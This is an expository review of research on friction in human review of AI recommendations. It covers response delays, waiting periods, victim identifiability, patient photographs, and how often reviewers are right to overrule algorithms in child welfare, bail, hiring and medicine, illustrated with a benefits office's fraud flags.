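Neither experiment shows that people decide better after waiting. Accepting €1 leaves a player with more money, but refusing an unfair offer on principle is not a mistake. An official who calms down could become fairer to a claimant, or more willing to tolerate something that deserved an objection.

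### Waiting for the AI's answer

Park, Barber and colleagues (2019) found in *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users' Assessments of the Algorithm's Accuracy* that slowing down an algorithm helped people judge how accurate it was. They gave parole as an example of a decision in which a slower algorithm might be better. Newer studies suggest that a wait can also change how people see the AI without making them better at spotting its mistakes.

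In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to complete writing and advice tasks with a chatbot that took 2, 9 or 20 seconds to start answering. The delay did not significantly change how people used the chatbot or how much they trusted its information. But those who waited 2 seconds rated the thoughtfulness of its answers at 5.8 out of 7, while those who waited longer rated it at 6.1. Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, 43 took it as a sign that the AI was thinking. Only five described using the time productively, for instance by rereading the instructions.

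In this experiment, the chatbot did no extra processing during the delay. If the benefits office delayed its red flag in the same way, caseworkers might assume the flag had been more carefully considered, which would make overreliance worse. Tan and colleagues cite research in which a message such as "Analyzing your request..." increased trust during a pause. The office would do better to show the claimant's file during the wait, with a note explaining that the flag comes later so that the caseworker can read the file first.

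Slowness can also reduce trust. Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans (2020), in *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions*, found that people had less confidence in predictions that an algorithm produced slowly. People think of prediction as hard for humans but easy for algorithms, so they don't treat an algorithm's extra effort as a sign of quality. A red flag is a prediction, so this result may apply more closely to the benefits office than the chatbot experiment does. But a general loss of trust would lead caseworkers to reject correct flags as well as wrong ones.

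Both of those studies measured impressions more than consequential choices. *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analysed votes on a French government website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed chatbots. Most answers appeared gradually, but the site sometimes showed a stored answer all at once. The same text won 57% of decisive votes when it appeared gradually and 29% when it appeared at once. Voters also called the instant version superficial or incorrect more often.

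Among answers that appeared gradually, slower ones had no detectable advantage, and each doubling of the wait in the first exchange reduced the chance of a follow-up question by about 1.3 percentage points. If caseworkers can question a chatbot about a claim, slow answers might therefore lead them to check less. But this effect may not carry over to caseworkers, because they have to finish the claim, whereas website visitors can leave whenever they like.

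### A minimum time before deciding

A minimum time affects only people who would otherwise have decided faster. If the office disables the "accept" button for 30 seconds, a caseworker who normally spends three minutes on a claim will hardly notice, while one who approves flags in two seconds will have to wait. The delay doesn't help someone who reads the file for three minutes and misunderstands it.

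Some evidence suggests that extra time reduces anchoring to an AI's answer. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi and colleagues, 2022) found that people with more time to decide moved further from the AI's prediction when it was wrong. Giving people more time on cases where the model had low confidence, together with an explanation, improved their decisions on those cases when the model was wrong. In the meal experiment, a 30-second wait for the AI's suggestion did about as well as the other forms of cognitive forcing.

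Whether people get time to think before or after they see advice may matter as much as how much time they get. Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, cite work by Zhi and colleagues in which early access to a language model influenced which information and positions people considered. People who began the task alone could reason better, but only if they had enough time. A caseworker with a minute per claim may gain little from seeing the flag late, because they have no time to form an opinion first.

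Chen and Gero tested six kinds of friction with 24 people who used a chatbot for short writing tasks. One hid the chatbot's answer behind a timer that revealed it for 15 seconds at a time. All six made the tasks slower and more demanding, and made people feel the result was more their own. The researchers decided against withholding each answer for a long time because it risked feeling punitive. The study did not measure whether people made fewer wrong decisions, and a feeling of ownership could make a caseworker more reluctant to reverse one.

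An office can't learn much about the effect of waiting by checking whether slower decisions are better, because people naturally spend longer on some cases than others. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports that people who took longer after seeing an AI's recommendation moved their answers further towards it. It warns against concluding that the extra time caused this, since deciding to change an answer and moving the slider also take time.

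The office could still check its records to see whether caseworkers use a minimum time to review the claim or just wait for it to pass. If the button unlocks after 30 seconds and a third of all approvals come within the next second, many caseworkers are probably just waiting. To find out whether the rule prevents errors, the office could add it to the randomised test on old claims suggested earlier.

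### Anger and inattention

Waiting periods for guns and contracts protect people from feelings or pressure that will soon pass. A gun buyer may be furious, and a customer may have a salesperson in the living room. A few days later the fury has faded and the salesperson has gone, so either person can choose differently without having learned anything new.

The evidence on gun purchases gives little reason to expect that a night's wait would improve routine casework, because a caseworker clicking through a queue is usually not angry with the claimant and may not have noticed much about them. If the caseworker accepts a flag on Monday without reading the file and the office asks again on Tuesday, the file is still unread, and the pressure from the manager and the backlog remains. A minimum time suits inattention better, since the file is at least on the screen while the caseworker waits.

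Some decisions with AI advice do resemble the gun purchase. A manager who has just argued with an employee might open a tool, see the employee rated as a poor performer, and dismiss them. A head teacher might use a risk score to decide whether to exclude a pupil an hour after a fight. A commander might choose targets on the day their soldiers were killed. In these cases the AI can supply a respectable reason for something the person already wants to do. A day's delay could help if that desire fades, even though the AI's advice stays the same.

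But waiting helps only if the feeling passes before the wait ends. For months after a child's death makes the news, social workers may be more afraid of missing the next case, and that fear would outlast an overnight pause. Other decisions can't wait at all. A caller's description may frighten someone choosing whom to send to a mental health emergency, but a delay could be fatal.

An organisation could test whether waiting changes its reviewers' decisions by asking them to decide some cases again the next day, with no new information. Some answers will change because human judgement is inconsistent, but those changes should go in both directions. If reviewers mostly become more lenient after a night's sleep, their first decisions were probably too heated. If hardly anything changes, a cooling-off period won't do much for the reviewers, though it may still help the person affected by the decision.

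### Time for the claimant to object

A delay before a decision takes effect can prevent harm even if the caseworker never thinks about the claim again. Suppose the office writes to the claimant, explains that the income data suggest a problem, and keeps paying for two weeks. The claimant sends a payslip showing that the data are out of date, and another staff member cancels the suspension before the claimant misses a rent payment. The five-day wait under the Brady Act may have worked partly in a similar way, by giving police time to find information the seller did not have.

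How much this helps depends on how many people respond. Let *W* be the number of wrongful suspensions and *t* the share of them that claimants get cancelled during the wait. Let *H* be the harm that each cancellation prevents, in money. On the other side, let *C* be the number of correct suspensions, *n* the length of the wait in weeks and *k* the weekly payment. Counting only these effects, the wait is worthwhile when:

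*W* × *t* × *H* > *C* × *n* × *k*

Suppose the office proposes 100 suspensions, of which 20 are wrong, and each claimant receives £100 a week. A two-week wait costs £16,000 in payments to the 80 people not entitled to them. If a quarter of the 20 wrongly flagged claimants get their suspensions cancelled in time, the wait protects five households, at £3,200 each. That could be worth paying if it stops a family from losing its home. If only 5% succeed, the wait protects one household for £16,000.

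The formula leaves out some benefits. The office might recover part of the £16,000, and the honest claimants who don't respond still get two more weeks of rent money. It also leaves out the staff needed to read what claimants send in.

A quarter may be too high. Most people in the form experiment that Sunstein described missed the deadline, and some honest claimants will fail to convince the office. Making it easier to respond could therefore be more worthwhile than a longer wait. Doubling the wait to four weeks would double its cost but might bring in few extra replies.

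Sovern's survey suggests that telling people about a right aloud gets more of them to use it. Among businesses that gave customers only a written notice of their right to cancel, 53% said that nobody ever used it, compared with 27% of those that also mentioned it aloud. The two groups of businesses may differ in other ways, but phoning each claimant would be cheap to test. The claimant could explain the missing payslip during the call, without having to understand a letter or fill in a form.

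This kind of delay works only when the office can safely warn the affected person. A bank can tell an applicant that it intends to refuse a loan, and an immigration office can invite more evidence before it refuses a visa. Police usually can't announce an arrest two weeks ahead, because the suspect might flee, and an army won't warn the person it plans to kill. In those cases someone else has to look for the evidence the affected person would have supplied, such as Angela Lipps's bank records.

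## Does seeing the person change the decision for the better?

Unlike a payslip, which gives the caseworker a fact, a photograph and a few sentences about the household give an impression of the claimant. Supporters of vivid information hope this will make caseworkers more careful and reduce the moral distance that Cummings described, but much of the research behind that hope is about charity.

### The identifiable victim effect

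In 1968 the economist Thomas Schelling observed that the death of a particular person provokes "anxiety and sentiment, guilt and awe, responsibility and religion", most of which disappears when the death is a statistic. The usual example is Jessica McClure, a toddler who fell into a well in Texas in 1987. The public sent more than $700,000 for her rescue. That money might have saved many more children if it had been spent on preventive health care.

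The effect is hard to test, because a name or a photograph identifies a person and also reveals something about them. Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, avoided this problem with a game in which every player started with $10 and half then lost it in a draw. Players who kept their money could share it with one of the losers, whom they knew only by a number. They gave $3.42 on average if they had already drawn that number, but $2.12 if they were about to draw it. The researchers also asked 234 people in Pittsburgh to give part of a $5 payment towards a house for a needy family. People gave $2.93 if the charity had already chosen the family from a list, and $2.33 if it had not yet chosen. That difference was only just statistically significant.

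A benefits office could not produce this effect by redesigning its screen, because every claim already belongs to one particular person. The caseworker is in the same position as a player who has drawn the number, so a portrait could only make the claimant more vivid and give the caseworker more information.

### Reasoning and sympathy

*Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2006) reports the best-known experiment. In it, 121 people at a university in Pennsylvania earned $5 for completing a survey and then received a letter asking for a donation to Save the Children. Some letters had a photograph and description of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali who faced severe hunger. Others had statistics about food shortages in Africa. Half the participants first read a short lesson on how people react more strongly to specific people than to statistics.

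| Average donation | No lesson | After the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Letter about Rokia | $2.83 | $1.36 |
| Letter with statistics | $1.17 | $1.26 |

The lesson halved donations to Rokia without significantly raising the others, so people became more consistent by giving less. In another experiment, donations to Rokia fell from $2.38 to $1.43 when her letter also included the statistics. In a third, people gave her less after doing arithmetic than after describing their feelings.

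If this carries over to casework, asking the caseworker for a written reason may cancel the effect of showing them a moving story. An office that did both would spend time on each and might make the same decisions as before. That need not be a bad result. Reasoning should weaken the influence of a sad photograph, but a hospital stay that explains a missed deadline is a reason in itself and should still count.

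Thinking can also help people who attract little sympathy. Small and colleagues describe an experiment by Skitka and colleagues on who should get subsidised AIDS treatment. When participants had a second mental task, both liberals and conservatives gave less to patients they blamed for their infection than to other patients. When participants could give the decision their full attention, liberals treated the two groups alike, but conservatives still gave less to those they blamed. A caseworker with forty claims waiting is more like the distracted participants.

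Identifying a person can increase anger as well as sympathy. Small and Loewenstein found in later work that people were angrier at identified wrongdoers and punished them more. A red flag marks the claimant as a possible fraudster, so a caseworker who believes the flag might treat the claimant more harshly after seeing their face.

### Failed replications

Larger studies have since cast doubt on the whole effect. In 2016 Lee and Feeley combined 41 results and found an average correlation of .05 between identifying a victim and helping, which accounts for about 0.25% of the variation in how much people help. The correlation was .10 when the appeal identified a single person, and slightly negative when it identified a group.

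Maier and colleagues reanalysed those results and found moderate evidence of publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish positive findings and leave out the rest. After correcting for it, they put the average at about .002. They also ran an adapted version of the Rokia experiment, with methods registered in advance, and found no effect. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in a database of replications, lists this as the only attempt to repeat the 2006 study.

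Majumder and colleagues (2024) tested the claim that people help one identified victim more than several. They asked 2,003 Americans to imagine donating up to $5 to save either one sick child or eight. Only some participants saw names, ages and a picture. Neither the number of children nor the identifying details made a detectable difference to donations.

The original result may be partly because the two letters differed in several ways. Hart, Lane and Chinn (2018), in *The elusive power of the individual victim*, point out that Rokia's letter had a picture, told a story, explained how the money would help and concerned only a child, while the other letter listed facts about whole populations. In two experiments with about 2,000 people in all, they removed or controlled for such differences and found that appeals about one person did no better than appeals about many.

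The corrected average of .002 may be too low. Replication Index's *Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth* argues that the statistical method behind it pulls uncertain estimates towards zero, and that an average of zero can hide real effects in opposite directions. But the new experiments do not depend on that method, and they showed no effect either.

The finding about deliberation has a little more support. In *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving*, Moche, Karlsson and Västfjäll (2024) cite another of their studies, in which prompts to deliberate reduced giving to one identified person without increasing giving to many.

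### From donors to officials

Given these results, a name and a face alone are unlikely to make people much more generous. The results are weaker evidence about officials, because donors can give as much or as little of their own money as they like, while a caseworker spends public money under rules and has to decide every claim in the queue. The details in the charity experiments also had no bearing on whether the person qualified for help, so the results don't show what happens when a reviewer learns a relevant fact, such as a hospital stay.

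The results do not show that portraits are harmless, either. Suppose photographs lead a caseworker to pay five claims they would otherwise have suspended, and to suspend five they would otherwise have paid. The number of claims paid stays the same, so an experiment that compared only averages would find no effect, even though ten people got a different decision because of how they looked. To detect this, the office could give several caseworkers the same past claim with different photographs and see whether their decisions vary with the photograph.

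Some vivid stories may turn people against the person in them. Hart and colleagues cite research by Iyengar in which Americans supported welfare policies less after a story about one poor person than after statistics on poverty. They also cite studies suggesting that a single case can lead people to hold the person responsible for their situation. Dawtry, Callan and colleagues combined experiments on why people sometimes think worse of innocent victims in *Victims, Vignettes, and Videos* (2020), and concluded that people do so more when the suffering has a stronger emotional impact. A claimant's account of a desperate month could therefore hurt the claim.

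Feelings are also a poor guide to behaviour. Across five experiments with 7,996 people, Moche and colleagues found that personal details changed participants' emotions but did not raise the amounts they said they would donate. In one experiment, people offered less after reading a letter from bereaved parents to their child than after reading a plain description of a hospital's work. Caseworkers could likewise sincerely say that photographs make them care more and still make the same decisions.

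### Patient photographs and empathy

The best-known claim that a photograph improves professional decisions comes from radiology. Turner and Hadas-Halpern (2008), in *The Effects of Including a Patient's Photograph to the Radiographic Examination*, added photographs to the files of 267 patients having CT scans at a Jerusalem hospital. All 15 radiologists who read the scans said they felt more empathy and reported reading more meticulously without taking longer. According to AuntMinnie's *Pictures add a lot of words to radiologists' reports* (2008), the radiologists' written reports also became longer and contained more recommendations.

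The researchers then picked 30 scans with incidental findings, which are abnormalities unrelated to the reason for the scan, and showed them to the same radiologists three months later without the photographs. In 80% of these cases the radiologists did not report the incidental findings the second time.

Some of that large drop may come from how the researchers chose the scans, since they selected ones on which someone had reported a finding the first time. Suppose a radiologist mentions a certain kind of harmless cyst only half the time. If researchers collect the scans on which the radiologist mentioned the cyst and have the radiologist read them again under identical conditions, about half of the mentions will disappear. A control group that never saw photographs could show how much of the drop came from this selection. The study had such a group, according to the Daily Herald, but the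 abstract gives no results for it. The number of repeated scans is also unclear, since a press release from the RSNA, the radiology society that hosted the conference, gives it as 81.

Reporting more incidental findings is not always better for patients. Diagnostic Imaging's *Will patient pics improve or harm interpretation quality* points out that it can lead to further scans, needle biopsies and anxiety over findings that turn out to be harmless. Similarly, a benefits caseworker who read each file more closely might find more discrepancies that are trivial but that the claimant would still have to explain.

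A photograph also draws attention away from the X-ray. Krupinski, Applegate and colleagues tracked the eyes of ten radiologists as they read 21 chest X-rays (*Impact of patient photos on visual search during radiograph interpretation*). When a photograph appeared beside the X-ray, the radiologists looked at the chest fewer times and for less time in total. This doesn't prove that they missed anything, but it is a reason to doubt that radiologists who feel more meticulous actually are.

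### Photographs as evidence

Photographs are much better at showing that a file belongs to the wrong patient. *Interpreting Radiographs with Concurrently Obtained Patient Photographs* (Tridandapani, Bhatti and colleagues, 2019) describes a camera that photographs the patient whenever a portable machine takes an X-ray. In three earlier experiments, researchers had mixed in X-rays from other patients.

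| Share of wrong-patient errors that radiologists noticed | Without photographs | With photographs |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 12.5% | 64% |
| Second experiment | 0% | 94% |
| Third experiment | 31% | 77% |

In the third experiment, reading an X-ray took about a minute with or without the photograph. Three of the paper's authors had ties to the company that developed the camera, but the gains are large and easy to explain. Tridandapani and colleagues also cite a children's hospital that reduced the risk of doctors placing orders in the wrong child's record by adding photographs to the step where they confirm an order.

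Such errors are rare, or at least rarely discovered. One large hospital found 67 in 1.7 million examinations, about one in 25,000. A photograph also helps only if someone looks at it. At Emory University Hospital in Atlanta, which had installed the cameras, a radiologist missed one mix-up because they had not looked at the photograph. A trainee noticed it six days later, when the new photograph showed a Black woman and the previous one a white woman.

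A photograph can also supply missing medical facts, such as whether a patient has a feeding tube, or where a diabetic patient's foot ulcer is, so the radiologist knows where to look for infected bone. Evidence that photographs make readings more accurate is still preliminary. Krupinski tested only six radiologists on 37 X-rays in *Impact of patient photos on detection accuracy, decision confidence, and eye-tracking parameters*.

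None of these advantages requires the radiologist to feel anything about the patient, and most would not carry over to the benefits office. A caseworker cannot tell from a claimant's face whether their income data are out of date. If two claimants share a name, the caseworker could open the wrong file, but could catch the mistake by checking the date of birth and reference number, without seeing either claimant.

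Showing the affected person can also compromise their privacy and dignity. Some of the Emory photographs showed patients on ventilators in intensive care. Wick, Tridandapani and colleagues (2023) report in *Lessons Learned in Change Management in Deploying Novel Informatics Solutions* that the staff who took the X-rays worried about patients' privacy and dignity, and about whether the hospital was using the cameras to monitor them. Some moved the trigger aside or unplugged the camera. Training reduced this but did not stop it. The hospital also taught staff to cover patients properly and added a button to prevent a photograph when one seemed inappropriate.

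Patients may feel differently when they choose the picture. In *Using Photographs to Bring Dignity to Patients and Help Clinicians Find Meaning*, Mendelson, Bandfield and colleagues (2023) interviewed 19 people who had a photograph of their choice above their hospital bed. One hoped it would remind staff that "I am more of a person than a sick body". Patients and staff said the pictures started conversations. The study did not measure medical decisions, and the benefit came largely from people meeting in the same room. A claimant would not see the portrait on a caseworker's screen, and nobody would ask them about it.

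### Victims and defendants in court

Courts have argued for decades about how much of a person a decision-maker should see. In *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976), the US Supreme Court struck down mandatory death sentences partly because they treated defendants as "a faceless, undifferentiated mass". Defendants who face execution can therefore present mitigating evidence, such as childhood abuse or mental illness. In *Payne v. Tennessee* (1991), the court also allowed sentencing juries in death penalty cases to hear how a murder had affected the victim's family.

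Mitigating evidence is often very moving, but it can still be relevant. A history of abuse can affect how much blame a defendant deserves, and a juror could accept this without liking the defendant. An office that removed every upsetting detail from its files would lose such facts.

Victim impact statements are harder to defend on the same ground. Supporters can argue that harm to a family is part of what makes a crime serious. But a victim with eloquent relatives may then seem to matter more than one who left no family, and the killer had no control over that difference. Legal scholars also fear that the statements replace reason with emotion, and research on whether they do is mixed.

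The case for vivid evidence is weakest when the jury is deciding who committed the crime. A murder victim's appearance in life is normally irrelevant to that question, but several US states have laws that let prosecutors show jurors a photograph of the victim alive at this stage. In an experiment with white mock jurors, photographs of a murdered woman's body led to more guilty verdicts if she was white or Latina, but not if she was Black. When jurors also saw a photograph of her alive, convictions rose only if she was white. The jurors' extra sympathy, or anger on the victim's behalf, depended on her race.

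A detail can be relevant to one decision and irrelevant to another, even within the same trial. The suffering of a victim's family may matter in sentencing, but it can't help a jury decide whether the police arrested the right person.

### Faces in hiring

A photograph on a job application shows an applicant's apparent race and sex, rough age and attractiveness, and sometimes a headscarf or a visible disability. For most jobs, none of this helps to predict how well the person will work, but it can prompt prejudice. An employer who thinks a candidate "looks reliable" may not recognise that as a reaction to a face. The earlier finding that judges' bail decisions varied with defendants' mugshots suggests that professional experience does not prevent this.

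The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the laws against discrimination at work, advises employers not to ask applicants for a photograph. An employer that needs one for identification can get it after the applicant accepts an offer, when it can no longer influence the decision to make one. A benefits office could similarly check identity when someone first applies and leave the photograph out of what the caseworker sees later.

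Showing a recruiter a candidate's face is no safer when an AI has scored the candidate. A recruiter who sees a score of 62 out of 100 has to decide how much to trust it, and a photograph can influence that decision. If recruiters override low scores for candidates who look like themselves and accept them for everyone else, the photograph will have made their review of the software's scores discriminatory.

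### What belongs on the caseworker's screen

The important design question about a vivid detail is what it would change. Some details are relevant to the decision. Others only move the caseworker, like a claimant's well-chosen phrase, or invite discrimination, like a face. How strongly a detail affects the caseworker does not show which kind it is.

Suppose the model has flagged a claim for housing support because the claimant's stated income is lower than the figure in the payroll data. The office asked for payslips by 24 April and received none. The caseworker opens the claim on 28 April. The file also contains a letter from a hospital, a handwritten note and a family photograph.

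| Detail | What it could change | Where to show it |
|---|---|---|
| The payroll data are from January | Whether the flag is right | Beside the flag |
| The claimant was in hospital from 8 to 27 April | Whether the missing payslips count against them | Beside the flag, without the diagnosis |
| Rent is due on 1 May and the claimant has no savings | How much harm a wrongful suspension would do | At the next step, where the caseworker chooses what to do |
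| "I haven't slept for a week" | How sorry the caseworker feels | In the file, but not on the screen |
| The claimant's name | Assumptions about ethnicity and sex | Hidden until after the decision |
| A photograph of the claimant with two children | Sympathy, and assumptions about race and character | Nowhere in the decision process |

The rent date is another reason to have the caseworker judge the flag before deciding what to do about it. Being close to eviction does not make someone eligible, so the date should not affect whether the caseworker believes the payroll data. But it is a good reason to phone for the payslips before stopping the money. Showing the date only after the caseworker has judged the flag keeps it from influencing that judgement while still letting it inform what they do next.

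Some details belong in more than one category. A disability might explain why someone missed an appointment, but it might also prompt prejudice. The office can reduce that risk by showing only what the rule requires, such as "unable to attend for medical reasons, evidence checked". The photograph also shows that the claimant has two children, which may affect the amount of the payment, and the screen can give that as a number. If the note about not sleeping suggests an illness, the office should ask about it with the same question it asks every claimant.

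This design has limits. A caseworker who opens the hospital letter will see the claimant's name, and may guess their background from their address or writing style. Collecting and checking the facts also takes time, and a claimant who is ashamed of an illness may never mention it. A line about rent due on 1 May might reduce moral distance less than a face would, although the research on donations gives little reason to think a face would do much.

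A tool that leaves out portraits can still include other pictures. A photograph of a damp wall can be the best evidence that a flat is unfit to live in, and up-to-date satellite images might have saved the school in Minab.

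## When reviewers overrule the AI, are they right?

A caseworker who sees the hospital dates beside a red flag may dismiss the flag. Supporters of friction want more overrides like this, but extra overrides help only if enough of them are correct. Much of the dispute therefore depends on how well reviewers can tell when the AI is wrong.

### How friction can turn harmful as AI improves

Suppose an office adds a friction step to *N* cases. Let *e* be the share of cases in which the AI is wrong. Let *c* be the extra share of its errors that reviewers catch because of the friction, and *w* the extra share of its correct outputs that they wrongly overturn. Then:

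net errors prevented = *N*[*e* × *c* − (1 − *e*) × *w*]

The table shows how 1,000 claims would be affected by a step that catches another 20% of the AI's errors but also overturns another 2% of its correct outputs.

| AI's error rate | Errors prevented | Errors caused | Net errors prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40 | 16 | 24 |
| 10% | 20 | 18 | 2 |
| 5% | 10 | 19 | −9 |
| 2% | 4 | 20 | −16 |

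When the AI's error rate is 10%, the step prevents two errors on balance. At 5% it adds nine, because caseworkers have half as many errors to catch and slightly more correct outputs to wrongly change. The step breaks even when the error rate is *w* / (*c* + *w*), which is about 9% here. In the meal experiment, *c* was about 19% and *w* about 5%, so that kind of friction would add errors on balance if the AI was wrong less than about 21% of the time. A step that helped when an office tested it could therefore do harm if the supplier's next update makes the AI more accurate.

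Both *c* and *w* may also change as the model improves. Caseworkers who notice that it is usually right may overturn fewer of its correct outputs, but *w* would have to fall by almost half for the step to break even at a 5% error rate. The errors that remain may be harder to spot, which would lower *c*.

The step could still be worthwhile at a 5% error rate, but only if each error it prevented did at least 1.9 times as much harm as each error it introduced.

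Most field studies measure overrides that reviewers made without added friction. The extra overrides that friction produces could be right less often, since even without friction, reviewers presumably reject the advice they are most sure is wrong.

### Call screeners and a faulty score

Some of the best evidence that reviewers can catch an AI's errors comes from a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Workers on the county's child welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 they began to see a score from 1 to 20 estimating the risk that a child would later have to leave home or become the subject of another report. The software miscalculated some of the inputs, often recording a zero where there should have been some history, so workers sometimes saw the wrong score.

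De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared workers' decisions with both the score shown on the screen and the correct score. When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of the cases whose correct score was higher, and about 30% of the others. The extra investigations seem to have been justified. After investigators visited, the agency offered services in more than half of the cases with understated scores, compared with 15% of the others.

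Workers were worse at spotting scores that were too high. The software labelled the riskiest cases "mandatory", and workers needed a supervisor's approval to skip investigating one. They declined to investigate 43% of the cases labelled mandatory by mistake, compared with 34% of all mandatory cases. They were somewhat more likely to reject a label when it was wrong, but they still followed more than half of the wrong ones.

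The workers had heard or read about the call itself, and they could open the family's records, where the history was correct. Because those records contradicted the score, this kind of error was unusually easy to catch. If a model has accurate data but has learned to treat seasonal work as a sign of fraud, a caseworker who opens the file will find no mistake in it. The workers had also learned to do the job without a score, and De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether staff who started later would do as well. The study treats the corrected score as the right answer, although that score could itself be a poor guide to what a child needed.

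### A randomised trial in child protection

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026), a trial in Colorado, comes closer to measuring whether children were better off. It covered 4,681 children over 17 months. Teams of about five social workers decided which families to investigate, and for randomly selected families they could also see a score similar to Allegheny's.

Children in that group later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, a difference just short of statistical significance. A combined measure of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment also fell, and that drop was just significant. The teams did not investigate more families overall, or more of the children with high scores. They seem to have used the score as an aid to thinking about the case rather than as an instruction.

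The trial's nearest equivalent to an override is a child with the highest score, 20, whom the team decided not to investigate. When teams could not see the score, some of these children later came to serious harm, and the group's average harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above the norm. When teams could see the score, the average was only 0.1 above. The difference could be due to chance, but it suggests that teams who saw a 20 and chose not to investigate usually had a good reason. They knew about the current allegation, an important fact that the score left out.

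Workers and the algorithm also seem to have corrected each other's treatment of different groups. When teams didn't have the score, they investigated low-scoring Black children far more often than other low-scoring children, but this gap almost disappeared when they had it. The algorithm alone would have investigated more Hispanic and low-income children than the workers did, with no sign that this would have reduced harm more. But only 170 of the children were Black, and most estimates for particular groups are imprecise.

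State law requires some investigations whatever the score, so the algorithm never decided alone. Grimon and Mills estimated what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. Even on assumptions that favoured the algorithm, workers who had the score did slightly better than the algorithm would have alone, though the difference in harm was not statistically significant.

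### Bail judges

Judges in a large city in the eastern United States did much worse. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) analysed 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm recommended releasing or detaining each defendant. Judges overrode 18% of its recommendations, including 12% of those to release and 54% of those to detain.

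A judge might override the algorithm only out of leniency, so the researchers compared the two at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, for example, they estimated how many would have missed court or been arrested again if the algorithm had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. On average, such misconduct was 2.4 percentage points more common among the defendants the judges released than among those the algorithm would have released. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% chose their overrides no better than chance.

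The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm. They had about as many years of experience as the rest but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail, while the others gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also overreacted after a case in which a defendant was arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, and their release rate in unrelated cases fell by as much as 12 percentage points, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024).

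The estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to reliably identify the best ones and let only them override the algorithm. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that when judges faced the public scrutiny of a competitive election, they followed more of the recommendations to detain just before the vote, but misconduct changed little.

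Supporters of friction can reasonably point out that these judges usually made up their minds from a written report, before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes. The study is therefore strong evidence against hurried overrides but weaker evidence about what the same judges would do if they had to look into a case. Still, the judges had information that the algorithm lacked, and most of them used it badly.

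### Hiring managers

Managers who hire against a test's advice have a similar record. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that used an online test to rate applicants for low-skilled service jobs as green, yellow or red. Managers could ignore the rating. After the firms adopted the test, 445 managers made about 91,000 hires. The researchers counted an exception whenever a manager hired a yellow applicant while a green one was not hired, or a red applicant while a green or yellow one was not hired.

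Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. A manager whose exception rate was one standard deviation above average hired people whose time in the job was about 6% shorter. Early departures mattered to the firms because they paid for weeks of training and half of their workers left within 99 days.

The data did not include job offers, so some exceptions may have happened only because the green applicants said no. The researchers therefore looked at applicants whom a manager had passed over and then hired in a later month. Passed-over greens stayed about 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them, and passed-over yellows stayed about 12% longer than those reds. The gap between passed-over greens and the yellows hired ahead of them was 4% and could easily be due to chance.

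Hoffman and colleagues considered whether managers might have been looking for productive workers rather than ones who would stay longer. They could check output per hour for about a quarter of the hires, and found no sign that exceptions raised it. They caution that a manager's judgement may be worth more in skilled jobs.

These results agree with the research since Meehl on formulas and experts, but the child protection studies fit that research less well. Having information the model lacks is not enough to make reviewers' overrides right, since judges and managers had such information too. The hotline workers' extra information was the allegation itself, which bears directly on whether a child is in danger, while a manager's was often an impression from an interview. Friction that sends a caseworker to a particular document is therefore more likely to help than friction that only asks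 the caseworker to reconsider.

### AI alone and doctors with AI

Medicine has the most direct comparisons between AI alone and AI with a human reviewer. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 doctors worked through written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%, according to Sánchez. The doctors with access may have asked GPT-4 the wrong questions or dismissed good suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but the trial did not test either explanation.

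Doctors did better in later trials. Stanford University (2025) reported that in a trial on treatment decisions, doctors with a chatbot performed as well as the chatbot alone. In *From Tool to Teammate*, 70 clinicians used a version of GPT-4 that compared its diagnosis with theirs and commented on the disagreements. They scored 85% when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when they gave theirs first, compared with 75% for clinicians using conventional resources. Neither AI-assisted score was statistically different from the AI's own, and making clinicians decide first had no clear benefit.

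*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) gives enough detail to show whether doctors were right to overrule the AI. In the study, 46 doctors answered 736 questions about skin disease. They first answered alone, then saw the AI's answer with its sources, judged whether each source supported it, and gave a final answer, which is a fair amount of friction. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones, raising their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%.

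The AI would have done better without them. The published counts imply the following:

| | AI right (644) | AI wrong (92) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor's final answer right | 577 | 31 |
| Doctor's final answer wrong | 67 | 61 |

The AI alone was right 87.5% of the time. Doctors corrected 31 of its errors but gave a wrong answer 67 times when the AI had given them the right one. When only the doctor or the AI was right, it was the AI about two-thirds of the time. A step that made these doctors more sceptical in general would probably have lowered their accuracy, because they already rejected too much correct advice.

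When the AI was wrong and the doctor had started with the right answer, the doctor kept it in 23 of 25 cases if none of the sources seemed to support the AI, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. Asking doctors to check the sources also evidently didn't protect them from a source that looked convincing, though a better step might.

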